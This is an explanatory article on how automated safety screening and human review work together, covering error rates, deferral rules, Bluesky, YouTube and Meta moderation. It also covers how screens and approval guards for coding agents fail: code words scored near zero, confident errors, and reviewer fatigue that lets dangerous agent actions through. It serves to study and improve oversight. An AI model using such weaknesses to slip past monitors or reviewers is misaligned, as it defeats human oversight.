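# Human review as the fallback in automated AI safety screening, and what a clean screening result shows

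## How automated screening and human review fit together

Automated safety screening uses software to separate content, requests or actions that can go ahead from those that might break a rule. Social media platforms apply it to posts and images. AI companies apply it to prompts, model answers, training text and the actions of agents, which are AI systems that edit files or run commands with little supervision. The volume is usually far more than people could read. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected the public tweets from a single day in September 2022, a total of 375 million. Companies therefore have software check everything, or nearly everything, and use human review as a fallback for the small part it sets aside, which they don't trust the software to settle alone.

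The arrangement corrects one kind of mistake fairly well but barely corrects another. Following a single item through the process shows why.

### The path of one item

Suppose someone posts a photograph on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions as an open log. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used that log and some published code to work out what happens next. Bluesky sends the image to Hive AI, a commercial service whose classifiers (models trained to sort inputs into categories) return a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual categories. A rule engine called Automod then compares some of those scores with fixed cut-offs, or thresholds. If the self-harm score is 0.96 or higher, the post gets a self-harm label and, by default, users see a warning before they see the picture. If every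 score that Automod reads stays under its cut-off, the post passes. All this typically takes seconds, and no person is involved. (The code dates from April 2024, and Bluesky may have changed its rules since.)

Moderators label rude posts and threats by hand, with a median delay of eight days for rudeness and nearly eleven for threats. They mostly look at posts that users have reported or that have surfaced in some other way.

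Other companies' pipelines have the same parts. A screen is an automated rule or model that examines an item and produces a score or a match. A threshold determines whether a given score means the system passes the item, blocks it or sends it to a person. A flag is the screen's mark that an item may be harmful, and deferral means handing the decision to a human reviewer. Predicting and acting can be separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a second system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team. The same model can therefore be used with a strict rule or a lax one. Companies can also run screens in series, so that a slower and better model checks what a fast one has picked out.

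OpenAI's automated screening uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context and find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. Not every detection reaches human review. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes an automatic warning or a blocked response as the typical result.

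Many screens use heuristics that test for an easily checked stand-in for harm, such as a word on a banned list, a command missing from an allowlist or a score over a cut-off. *SoK* (2022), a survey of content moderation, gives the example of deleting any post that enough users have flagged. Such rules run fast and cost little. They are also easy to explain to a user or an auditor, and Singh and colleagues suggest this may be why Bluesky keeps its own rules so rigid.

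The drawback is that a rule catches only what its author specified. Singh and colleagues ran Automod on 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and it flagged 47. They read the other 289 and judged 36 of them harmful. In 22 of the 36, a category that Automod uses had scored between 0.55 and its cut-off. The classifier had detected something, but the score was too low to trigger the rule, which treats a post scoring 0.89 for sexual activity the same as one scoring 0.10. The other 14 scored high only on categories that had no rule. Sending posts that scored just below a cut-off to human reviewers would have given them many of the 22 to check, but none of the 14. How far below the cut-off to extend review depends on how serious each kind of error is.

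### Counting the errors

A screen can pass a harmful item (a miss, or false negative) or flag or block a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). The share of harmful items among those passed, and among those flagged or blocked, depends on the screen's error rates and just as much on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful before screening.

Suppose an automated screen checks 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The screen catches 85% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

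| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 850 | 9,990 | 10,840 |
| Passed | 150 | 989,010 | 989,160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the screen catches, here 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. The miss rate is the remaining 15%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 850 out of 10,840, or about 7.8%. Roughly twelve of every thirteen items in the reviewer's queue are therefore harmless.

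This result is mostly due to the rarity of harmful items, not a bad screen. A harmful item is 85 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (85% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 85. The odds started at 1 to 999, so after a flag they are still only about 1 to 12. To make half the flags correct at this base rate, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.085% without losing any recall. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to courts' "high-risk" flags for rare violence. Security engineers have known about the problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detectors need a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still has no clear idea how low that rate must be.

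Lowering the threshold for flagging content catches more harm but also sends reviewers more harmless items, and raising it does the reverse. Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold for hate speech, which made up 0.29% of tweets in their sample. The scores were still useful for ranking tweets for review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a reviewer reading only those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

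The passed pile is easier to misread. In the example it holds 989,160 items, of which 150 are harmful, so about 99.98% of what the screen passed is harmless. A company could report truthfully that nearly everything it lets through is clean, and 15% of the harm would still have got through. The two percentages have different denominators. One divides the misses by everything that passed, the other by everything harmful. When harm is rare and false alarms are few, the harmful share of the passed pile is close to

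(1 − recall) × base rate,

and with a base rate of 0.1% that product stays at or below 0.1% whatever the recall. A screen that flagged nothing at all would pass a pile that was 99.9% clean. It would even win on plain accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, with 99.9% against 99.0% for the screen in the table. Google's *Accuracy, precision, recall*, a page from its machine-learning course, advises against using accuracy on data this lopsided.

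Singh and colleagues read 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 27, a recall of 22%, even though 97.9% of the 994 unlabelled posts were clean. The recall estimate is rough because it rests on only 27 harmful posts (the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 41%), but even the top of that range is low. The researchers also checked 1,000 labelled posts, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm, and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of them. Anyone who checked only the labelled posts would have thought the system worked well.

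Courts have faced the same problem in lawsuits where software sorts company documents into relevant and irrelevant. Lawyers call the relevant share of the discarded documents the elusion rate. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a party sampled almost 2,400 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. According to the law firm Sidley's account of the order, Favro, who ruled on the issue, thought the figure might be misleading because the discarded set included so many irrelevant documents. The sample also contained none of the 28 documents that a later search found.

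### What the review queue cannot show

Reviewers see only what the screen flags. In the million-item example, they read 10,840 items and release the 9,990 they recognise as harmless, which leaves 850 harmful ones. The other 150 harmful items never enter the queue, so reviewers cannot find them however carefully they read. Human review of flags can therefore raise precision almost to 100%, but it cannot raise recall, and it lowers recall a little if reviewers wrongly dismiss some true cases.

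OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that expert human review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". This rule sensibly keeps staff out of private conversations that nothing has marked as suspicious, but this review therefore cannot reveal how much abuse the classifier misses.

A company also cannot tell from the review queue how many harmful items the screen missed. A second stream of a million items might contain 5,000 harmful ones and go through a much worse screen, with 17% recall and the same 1% false-alarm rate. That screen would flag 850 harmful items and 9,950 harmless ones, so reviewers would have almost the same workload as before, with the same precision of just under 8%. But the screen would miss 4,150 harmful items instead of 150.

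Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses an invented cancer programme with 500 patients as an example. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients were typical of their groups, the full programme would contain about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, and the scan would be catching 57%. The true figure would be higher if doctors chose the 40 because they already looked unwell, as they may have. If nobody with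 a normal scan had received a biopsy, apparent recall would have been 100%. Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and the medical one to Begg and Greenes in 1983.

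Another advantage of false alarms is that people who lose an account by mistake can appeal, and companies count the appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, a transparency page from the developer of the Claude models, lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. It has no corresponding number for accounts that broke the rules and escaped detection, whose owners have no reason to appeal.

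Misses do come to light in other ways. The 2020 survey *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* lists the platform's own enforcement system and user reports as the two sources of what human reviewers receive. User reports work tolerably on a public network, where strangers see the post, but much less well for a private chat with an AI model, where the only witness may be the person misusing it. Sometimes a new detector exposes what earlier checks had let through. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, reports that one AI system stops 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no existing review team had caught. Until then, the review teams' own records could not have shown those attempts as misses.

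The imbalance can also affect how the screen is retrained. Meta says its technology learns from each human decision. If those decisions concern only flagged items, the retrained model gets plenty of examples of harmless items it should stop flagging and hardly any of the harmful items it missed. It may well become more precise, but the team would have little way of telling whether recall had changed.

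### Three jobs for a reviewer

"Human review" covers at least three different jobs, and only one of them bears on misses.

Human reviewers most often check whether the screen was right to flag an item. When the screen has low precision, they spend much of their time on false flags, which is why platforms rank the queue. Meta gives priority to posts that could lead to offline harm and posts that are spreading widely, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*. Ranking can't fully make up for a shortage of reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers working down a ranked list of tweets and estimated that the moderator numbers platforms had reported would prevent about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech.

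Deciding an uncertain case is different from checking a verdict, because the screen has not reached a firm one. The score falls in a middle band, or the rule does not fit, and the company wants a person's judgment. What reviewers add depends on what they can see. If they have no more context than the classifier had, their opinion is not obviously better. In The Markup's *How automated content moderation works even when it doesn't work* (2024), a former Facebook moderation worker said he could barely see anything beyond the post itself, so he would have missed a slur spelled out over a series of images. The Bluesky annotators also lacked context for replies, which they had to judge without the thread above them. They agreed with the platform's labels on only 71.5% of replies, compared with 90.9% of stand-alone posts.

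Auditing means reading items that the screen passed. Of the three jobs, only auditing can find harmful items the screen missed, and if the audited items are a random sample, reviewers can also estimate how many it missed. YouTube and Meta publish estimates based on this kind of sampling. Auditing takes a lot of work when harm is rare. In the million-item example, a random audit of 10,000 passed items would contain one or two harmful ones on average, and about 22% of such audits would contain none, even though the screen missed 15% of the harmful items.

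*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used human review both to confirm flags and to audit the comments that passed. The researchers ran 97 classifiers over Reddit comments and flagged a comment when at least 80 of them agreed. They deliberately set this threshold low because people would check the flags, and about one flagged comment in five turned out to break a norm. They also read a sample of unflagged comments, found that 1% broke a norm, and described this as a low false-negative rate. But that 1% is the share of unflagged comments that broke a norm, which is easily confused with the false-negative rate, the share of norm-breaking comments that went unflagged. If the classifiers had flagged 5% of all comments, for instance, the flagged violations would make up 1% of all comments and the unflagged ones 0.95%, so the screening would miss nearly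 half of all violations.

An audit can also search for likely misses instead of sampling at random. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations with Claude by topic. The researchers chose groups that looked worrying but had few flags, and found that the company's classifiers often overlooked translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers had flagged 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. This kind of search finds types of misses that a random sample of ordinary size would probably not include. It cannot be used to estimate what share of all harm gets through, because the researchers did not choose the groups at random.

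Even a proper random audit of passed items misses any harmful item that the screen flagged but a reviewer dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs on document review, cites a law firm's study from June 2026 that measured recall in two ways. A sample of the documents that the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, which implied 100% recall. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how each document had been classified, put recall at 64%. The software had correctly sent the missing documents to reviewers, who marked them irrelevant. An audit of the whole pipeline therefore has to sample the flagged items that reviewers dismissed as well as the items they never saw.

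## Which items to send to a reviewer

A screen that can defer to a reviewer needs a rule for when to do so. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to the various errors, to refusals to answer and to correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for refusing and related the error rate to the share of refusals. In safety screening, Chow's rule is to defer an item when passing it and blocking it both have a higher expected loss than reviewing it.

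### Pricing a review

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, judging by what the screen can read. Passing a harmless item costs nothing, so the expected cost of passing is p times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. A reviewer who never makes a mistake costs only the review itself. If a miss costs m, a false alarm f and a review r, then review is the cheapest option when

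r/m < p < 1 − r/f.

Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 5 and a review as 1, and an item is harmful with probability p. Passing the item has an expected loss of 100p, which exceeds 1 when p is above 0.01. Blocking it has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), which exceeds 1 when p is below 0.80. If the reviewer is perfect, the screen should therefore send every item with p between 0.01 and 0.80 to review. It can pass an item at p = 0.005 or block one at p = 0.90, each with an expected loss of 0.5.

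Review helps most at p = 5/105, or about 0.048, rather than in the middle of that band. Without a reviewer, the screen would switch from passing to blocking at this point. Either decision has an expected loss of about 4.76 there, and a review reduces it by 3.76. At p = 0.50, where it is most uncertain whether the item is harmful, blocking has an expected loss of 2.50 and a review reduces it by only 1.50. Misses are so harmful in this example that reviewing an item with a 3% chance of harm helps more than reviewing one with a 50% chance.

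*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simpler version in which both errors cost the same. If a review costs a fraction c of an error, the review band runs from c to 1 − c. Only the side of a cut-off an item falls on affects the decision, so with c at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same one. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that a review must also cost less than an error, because otherwise deciding automatically would always cost less. In the example with unequal costs, no item is worth reviewing if a review costs more than 4.76.

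Real reviewers miss things, and this changes the band a great deal. Suppose a reviewer catches only half of the harmful items, never condemns a harmless one, and the platform passes whatever the reviewer clears. A review now costs 1 + 50p on average. That is cheaper than passing only when p is above 0.02, and cheaper than blocking only when p is below about 0.07. At p = 0.30 a review would cost 16 and blocking 3.50. The same calculation for other catch rates gives these bands:

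| Harmful items the reviewer catches | Items worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| 100% | p from 0.010 to 0.80 |
| 90% | p from 0.011 to 0.27 |
| 50% | p from 0.020 to 0.073 |
| Under 21% | none |

The upper end moves most because items there are likely to be harmful, and each one that a reviewer wrongly clears counts as a loss of 100. Even with a 90% catch rate, the screen should block anything above 0.27 without human review. A company that still wants a person to review those items first probably counts a false alarm as a loss of more than 5.

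The table assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of item, which is unlikely. Researchers who study learning to defer drop that assumption. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes their approach, in which developers train a classifier together with a second component that decides when to defer to a human. The training objective adds up the classifier's errors on the items it keeps, the humans' errors on the items it hands over, and a penalty for each deferral. The classifier can then be weaker on items that people judge well. Developers can also fit a deferral rule to a finished classifier, which is simpler and works with standard models.

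### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that p is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice, and that the costs are often unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

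Some harm gets through even when the probabilities are exactly right. Of a million items that each have a 0.5% chance of harm, about 5,000 will be harmful. With the costs above, the rule passes all million items, because reviewing them would cost 1,000,000 and passing them costs about 500,000. The company accepted these misses when it set those costs.

A wrong probability is more dangerous, because the company has not knowingly accepted the risk and receives no warning. Suppose drug sellers adopt a code word that is new to the screen. Of the posts that contain it, 30% are harmful, but the screen scores each one at 0.002. The average loss from passing one of these posts is 30, but the screen calculates 0.2 and passes it without review. Halving the lower cut-off from 0.01 to 0.005 would still leave these posts below it. The rule uses the score itself to decide which items are doubtful, so a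 harmful item wrongly scored near zero is never sent to a reviewer.

Researchers usually check scores for calibration. A screen is calibrated if its scores match how often items turn out to be harmful, so about 10% of the items it scores at 0.10 are harmful. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort items into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with its actual share of harmful items, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. A low error is necessary for Chow's rule to work well but not sufficient, because a screen that gave every item the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose what to review.

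*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin et al., 2021) distinguishes two sources of doubt. The first is disagreement among people about whether a comment is toxic, which more training data will not settle. The second is a gap in the model's training, for instance when a comment contains a new word or an odd spelling. An ordinary classifier's probability reflects only the first. To estimate the second, researchers train several copies of a model, or run one model several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the outputs vary. This method can miss gaps that all the copies share. If a code word is missing from the comments used to train ten copies, all ten can classify a post containing it as harmless.

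The researchers trained their models on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, where 9.6% were toxic, and tested them on comments from about 50 news sites, where 2.5% were. The standard model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites. It therefore ranked toxic comments below harmless ones much more often. Yet its expected calibration error improved from 0.025 to 0.013, and its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, because a model that tended to label comments harmless was right more often when fewer of them were toxic. A company that looked only at calibration and accuracy would have concluded that the model performed better on the news sites.

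Kivlichan and colleagues prefer to measure how well a model's uncertainty ranks its own mistakes above its correct answers. Their main version of this measure fell from 0.41 to 0.36, which they read as weaker uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text. But the drop is hard to interpret because the model also made fewer mistakes on the news comments, and that alone lowers the measure. Another version, which doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, rose slightly from 0.92 to 0.94. The fall in AUROC is a clearer warning. The researchers say a likely cause of confident errors is that models learn to rely on particular words or dialects, and then misjudge comments that reclaim a slur or quote one to object to it.

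### When reviewers have limited time

Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty. In practice, reviewers have a fixed number of hours, so reading one item means not reading another. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. One way to fit the work to the staff is to raise the penalty for a review until the band is small enough. In the worked example, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 narrows the band for a perfect reviewer from 0.01–0.80 to 0.03–0.40.

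Kivlichan and colleagues compared two other ways of filling a limited number of review slots. Many platforms use score-based review, in which moderators get the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Uncertainty-based review picks the comments with the highest value of p(1 − p), which are the ones scoring closest to 0.5. A simulated moderator who was always right read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. The researchers then calculated review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model would otherwise have got wrong. It determines how much review adds:

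accuracy with review = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency.

If a model is right 92% of the time and moderators read 5% of comments, a review efficiency of 40% brings accuracy to 94%.

Uncertainty-based review raised efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The whole system improved much less, by about 0.01 in AUROC and 0.05 in a related measure that gives more weight to the rare toxic comments. The efficiency lead also disappeared as review capacity grew. On the news comments, with standard training, score-based review became more efficient than uncertainty-based review once moderators could read about 2% of the total. The researchers' explanation is that these models flag harmless comments more often than they miss toxic ones, so a moderator who reads enough high-scoring comments corrects many errors. Uncertainty-based review still had the higher AUROC.

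Neither strategy accounts for how much worse one error is than the other. With the weights the worked example gives each error, a scarce review slot is best used on an item scoring about 0.05, which both strategies would reach only after a great many others. For platforms that need a moderator to approve every removal, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mix of high-scoring and uncertain items.

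In Lykouris and Weng's model, the standard for sending a post to review rises and falls with the length of the queue. The model sorts posts into types by their visible features. For each type, the platform estimates the loss that a review could prevent by multiplying the loss per period under the better automatic decision by how long such posts stay in circulation. It compares this loss with the delay that one more post would impose on the others, which it estimates from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A post joins the queue only if the preventable loss, suitably weighted, is at least as large as the delay.

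They give two reasons why fixed thresholds do worse. First, a threshold on average harm sends borderline types of post to review, but reviewers learn little if all the posts of that type are mildly harmful. Review would be worth more for a type that looks safe on average but includes a few very harmful posts. Second, fixed thresholds ignore changes in staffing and traffic, so the same cut-off can give reviewers too much work on a busy day and too little on a quiet one.

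Their simulation ran for 500,000 periods, with an average of 0.6 posts arriving per period. Reviewers could finish 0.45 posts per period most of the time and 0.10 when few were on shift. The researchers compared the queue-based rule with five policies that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted to arrivals and staffing. They measured each policy's loss against an idealised planner's with the same review capacity. The queue-based rule's loss stayed close to the planner's throughout, while the other policies' losses generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in circulation.

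The platform in that simulation already knew how harmful each type tended to be. A platform that has to learn this from its reviewers faces a different problem, because it gets labels only for the posts it sends them. Lykouris and Weng tested a common learning method that treats review as highly valuable for types whose harm is uncertain. In their example, one type of post was harmful half the time and stayed in circulation for 10,000 periods, while another was harmful 95% of the time but lasted only 1,000. The long-lived posts always had the longer queue, so reviewers never reached any of the 95% type. The method's estimate of that type's harm stayed at zero, and it kept misclassifying those posts for the whole run.

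Lykouris and Weng's remedy is to reserve one priority place in the queue for a post whose type the platform has not yet learned to classify. The reviewer's label settles that post and improves every later decision about its type. With this change, the system recognised the 95% type early. Because the place goes to types whose harmfulness is still in doubt, it doesn't replace a random audit of passed posts. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers are always right and that each type stays equally harmful over time. The second assumption would soon fail if people changed their wording to avoid detection.

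### Disagreement as a reason to defer

A platform can also look for signs of doubt without relying on the score, by changing an item in a way that should not matter and checking whether the decision changes. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) took English texts that people had labelled as hateful or not and generated versions that mixed Tamil with English, as many Tamil speakers do online. They removed about a quarter of the candidates for poor quality, leaving 3,017 pairs for testing.

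Their screen passed texts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. The researchers chose these cut-offs using separate English texts, then kept them fixed. They aimed to send as few texts as possible to review while passing at most 5% of hateful texts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The two versions got different decisions in 26.5% of the pairs. The disagreement rule sends these pairs to a reviewer and otherwise keeps the decision that both versions received. For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that deferred to a reviewer whenever the model's confidence was below 0.965.

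| Texts and rule | Hateful texts passed | Harmless texts flagged | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two cut-offs | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, two cut-offs | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Mixed, confidence rule | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, disagreement rule | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

On the mixed texts, the disagreement rule passed fewer hateful items than the confidence rule and needed less review, but it flagged more harmless texts. It passes few hateful texts because the screen seldom passes both the English and mixed versions of one. Of the hateful texts that the screen passed in English, it sent 79% of the mixed versions to review, flagged 12% and passed 9%. The rule passes only that last group, and 9% of 4.0% is a little over 0.3%. Wrong flags recur far more often than wrong passes. Of the harmless texts that the screen flagged in English, it flagged 67% again in the mixed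 version. These figures treat every text sent to review as handled correctly, so they leave out reviewers' mistakes.

This helps more with confident errors than Chow's rule does, because a text that scores near zero in one version may not in the other. Harm that is equally hard to detect in both versions still passes. The experiment also started from a clean English original, which a platform would not have for a post written in mixed language. The platform would have to produce a second version by translation or a similar step, and Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not measure the cost or errors of that step. They also warn that people who mix languages would face more scrutiny and delay than people who write in standard English.

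The results depend heavily on the model. MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech model that the researchers used without further training, gave different decisions for 61% of pairs. When given the texts entirely in Tamil, the researchers' own model sent 64% of them to review under the two cut-offs. A reviewer is unlikely to read that many as carefully as a few.

### A model of reviewer fatigue

All the studies so far assume that a reviewer's hundredth decision is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for coding agents. Many of these agents wait for a person's approval before taking a risky action, such as deleting files or deploying code. Turan argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a guard (the screen that decides which actions need approval) can make the system less safe by requiring approval too often.

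Turan wrote a test set of 125 agent actions and hand-labelled 42 as safe to run, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The set deliberately favours hard cases, including disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear actions for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe action to the reviewer. Escalating nearly everything gave the lowest overall penalty, though Turan notes that a ratio less extreme than 50 to 1 would have changed that result.

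To test how far reviewers would agree about the labels, Turan had a language model label all 125 actions in three roles: a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. The kappa was 0.52, which usually counts as moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so much of the disagreement reflects the roles Turan assigned. The result shows that "too risky to run" depends on one's tolerance for risk, but it is weak evidence of how often human reviewers would disagree.

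The fatigue result is also modelled, not measured on people. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which simulates fatigue in training by flipping the human's label with a probability that depends on an assumed fatigue curve. Turan uses a simpler curve, in which a reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action among the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous action that comes up 30th. If the guard puts twenty harmless requests ahead of it, the action comes up 50th and the chance drops to 50%.

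Turan then varied how much the guard escalated and counted the dangerous actions that either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed curve. The particular rates probably also depend heavily on the test set. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (about two-thirds) were dangerous, and the share would presumably be far lower in ordinary coding work. The formula also doesn't account for rest, so under it a reviewer is as tired the next morning as the night before. Turan proposes a study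 with real reviewers to find out when their attention starts to fail and how quickly.

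## YouTube and Meta: changing the human share and counting the misses

Research on deferral relies mostly on simulated reviewers, but two large platforms have changed the balance between software and human reviewers in practice and published figures from before and after. YouTube lost much of its review capacity to the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and let software remove more videos without human review. Meta decided in January 2025 that its software was removing too much, and cut back on automated removals.

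### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's software normally flags a suspicious video and a person decides what to do. On 16 March 2020 the company announced that it was reducing staff at some sites and that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review. In a running log of its pandemic measures, YouTube (2021) warned creators that it might remove more videos, including some that broke no rule.

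YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains how the company enforced its rules when it had too few people to settle the doubtful cases. It chose to remove more videos. Limiting enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. To soften the effect on creators, it stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

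The figures below come from YouTube's enforcement reports, as given in the company's statement, Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
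| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(TheWrap puts removals in the first quarter at 5.6 million, but BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* also has about six million.)

Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. Software working with less human checking therefore made many more confirmed mistakes. The total number of mistakes is much harder to estimate. YouTube's own staff judged that at least 161,000 of the videos removed in the second quarter were wrongly removed. If the appealed videos were typical of all removals, the number would be about 5.7 million. They probably weren't typical, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But creators who received no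 strike may not have bothered to appeal even when they were in the right. The appeals and removals counted in each quarter also don't match exactly, because creators have 30 days to appeal and some of the spring appeals concerned winter removals.

YouTube also says that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. Removals rose by 5.3 million between the two quarters, so it is at least plausible that millions of videos were wrongly removed.

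YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first, but the share of views going to videos that broke its rules did not fall. YouTube estimates this share, leaving out spam, with its violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate was 0.17–0.20% in the first quarter, 0.18–0.21% in the second and 0.15–0.17% in the third.

The extra removals may still have helped, since lockdown changed what people uploaded and watched, and the rate might have risen without them. But removing harmless videos or spam cannot lower the rate, and spam made up 28% of removals in that quarter. Many of the other videos may never have drawn many views. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline (2020), three-quarters of the removed videos had been viewed ten times or fewer.

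By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people, and that the company relied on trained evaluators for finer judgments about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. The return was gradual, and in April 2021 YouTube was still relying more on technology because infections had risen in some parts of the world. A YouTube help page now says that in most cases software flags a video and a trained person evaluates it before the company acts, as in the old arrangement.

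Removals have still stayed high. Google's *Transparency Center* reports more than 20.7 million videos removed in the second half of 2025, or over 10 million a quarter, which is not far below the 2020 record. The number of removals is therefore a poor guide to how much people are involved. The success rate of appeals has changed much more. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, creators appealed 482,453 of 9,456,987 removals in a recent quarter and won 72,301 of those appeals, or 15%.

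In 2020, YouTube lowered its standard for removal at the same time as it lost reviewers. Either change alone would have produced more false alarms, so the figures from that year don't isolate the value of human reviewers. YouTube could have separated the two effects by sending a random share of the flagged videos to its remaining reviewers and comparing their decisions with the automated ones.

### Meta in 2025

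In January 2025, by contrast, Meta announced that it would focus automated enforcement on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would rely more on users to report a post before it acted. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes".

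According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes, not counting actions against large spam attacks. Meta then switched off some error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases began to require several layers of review before removing anything.

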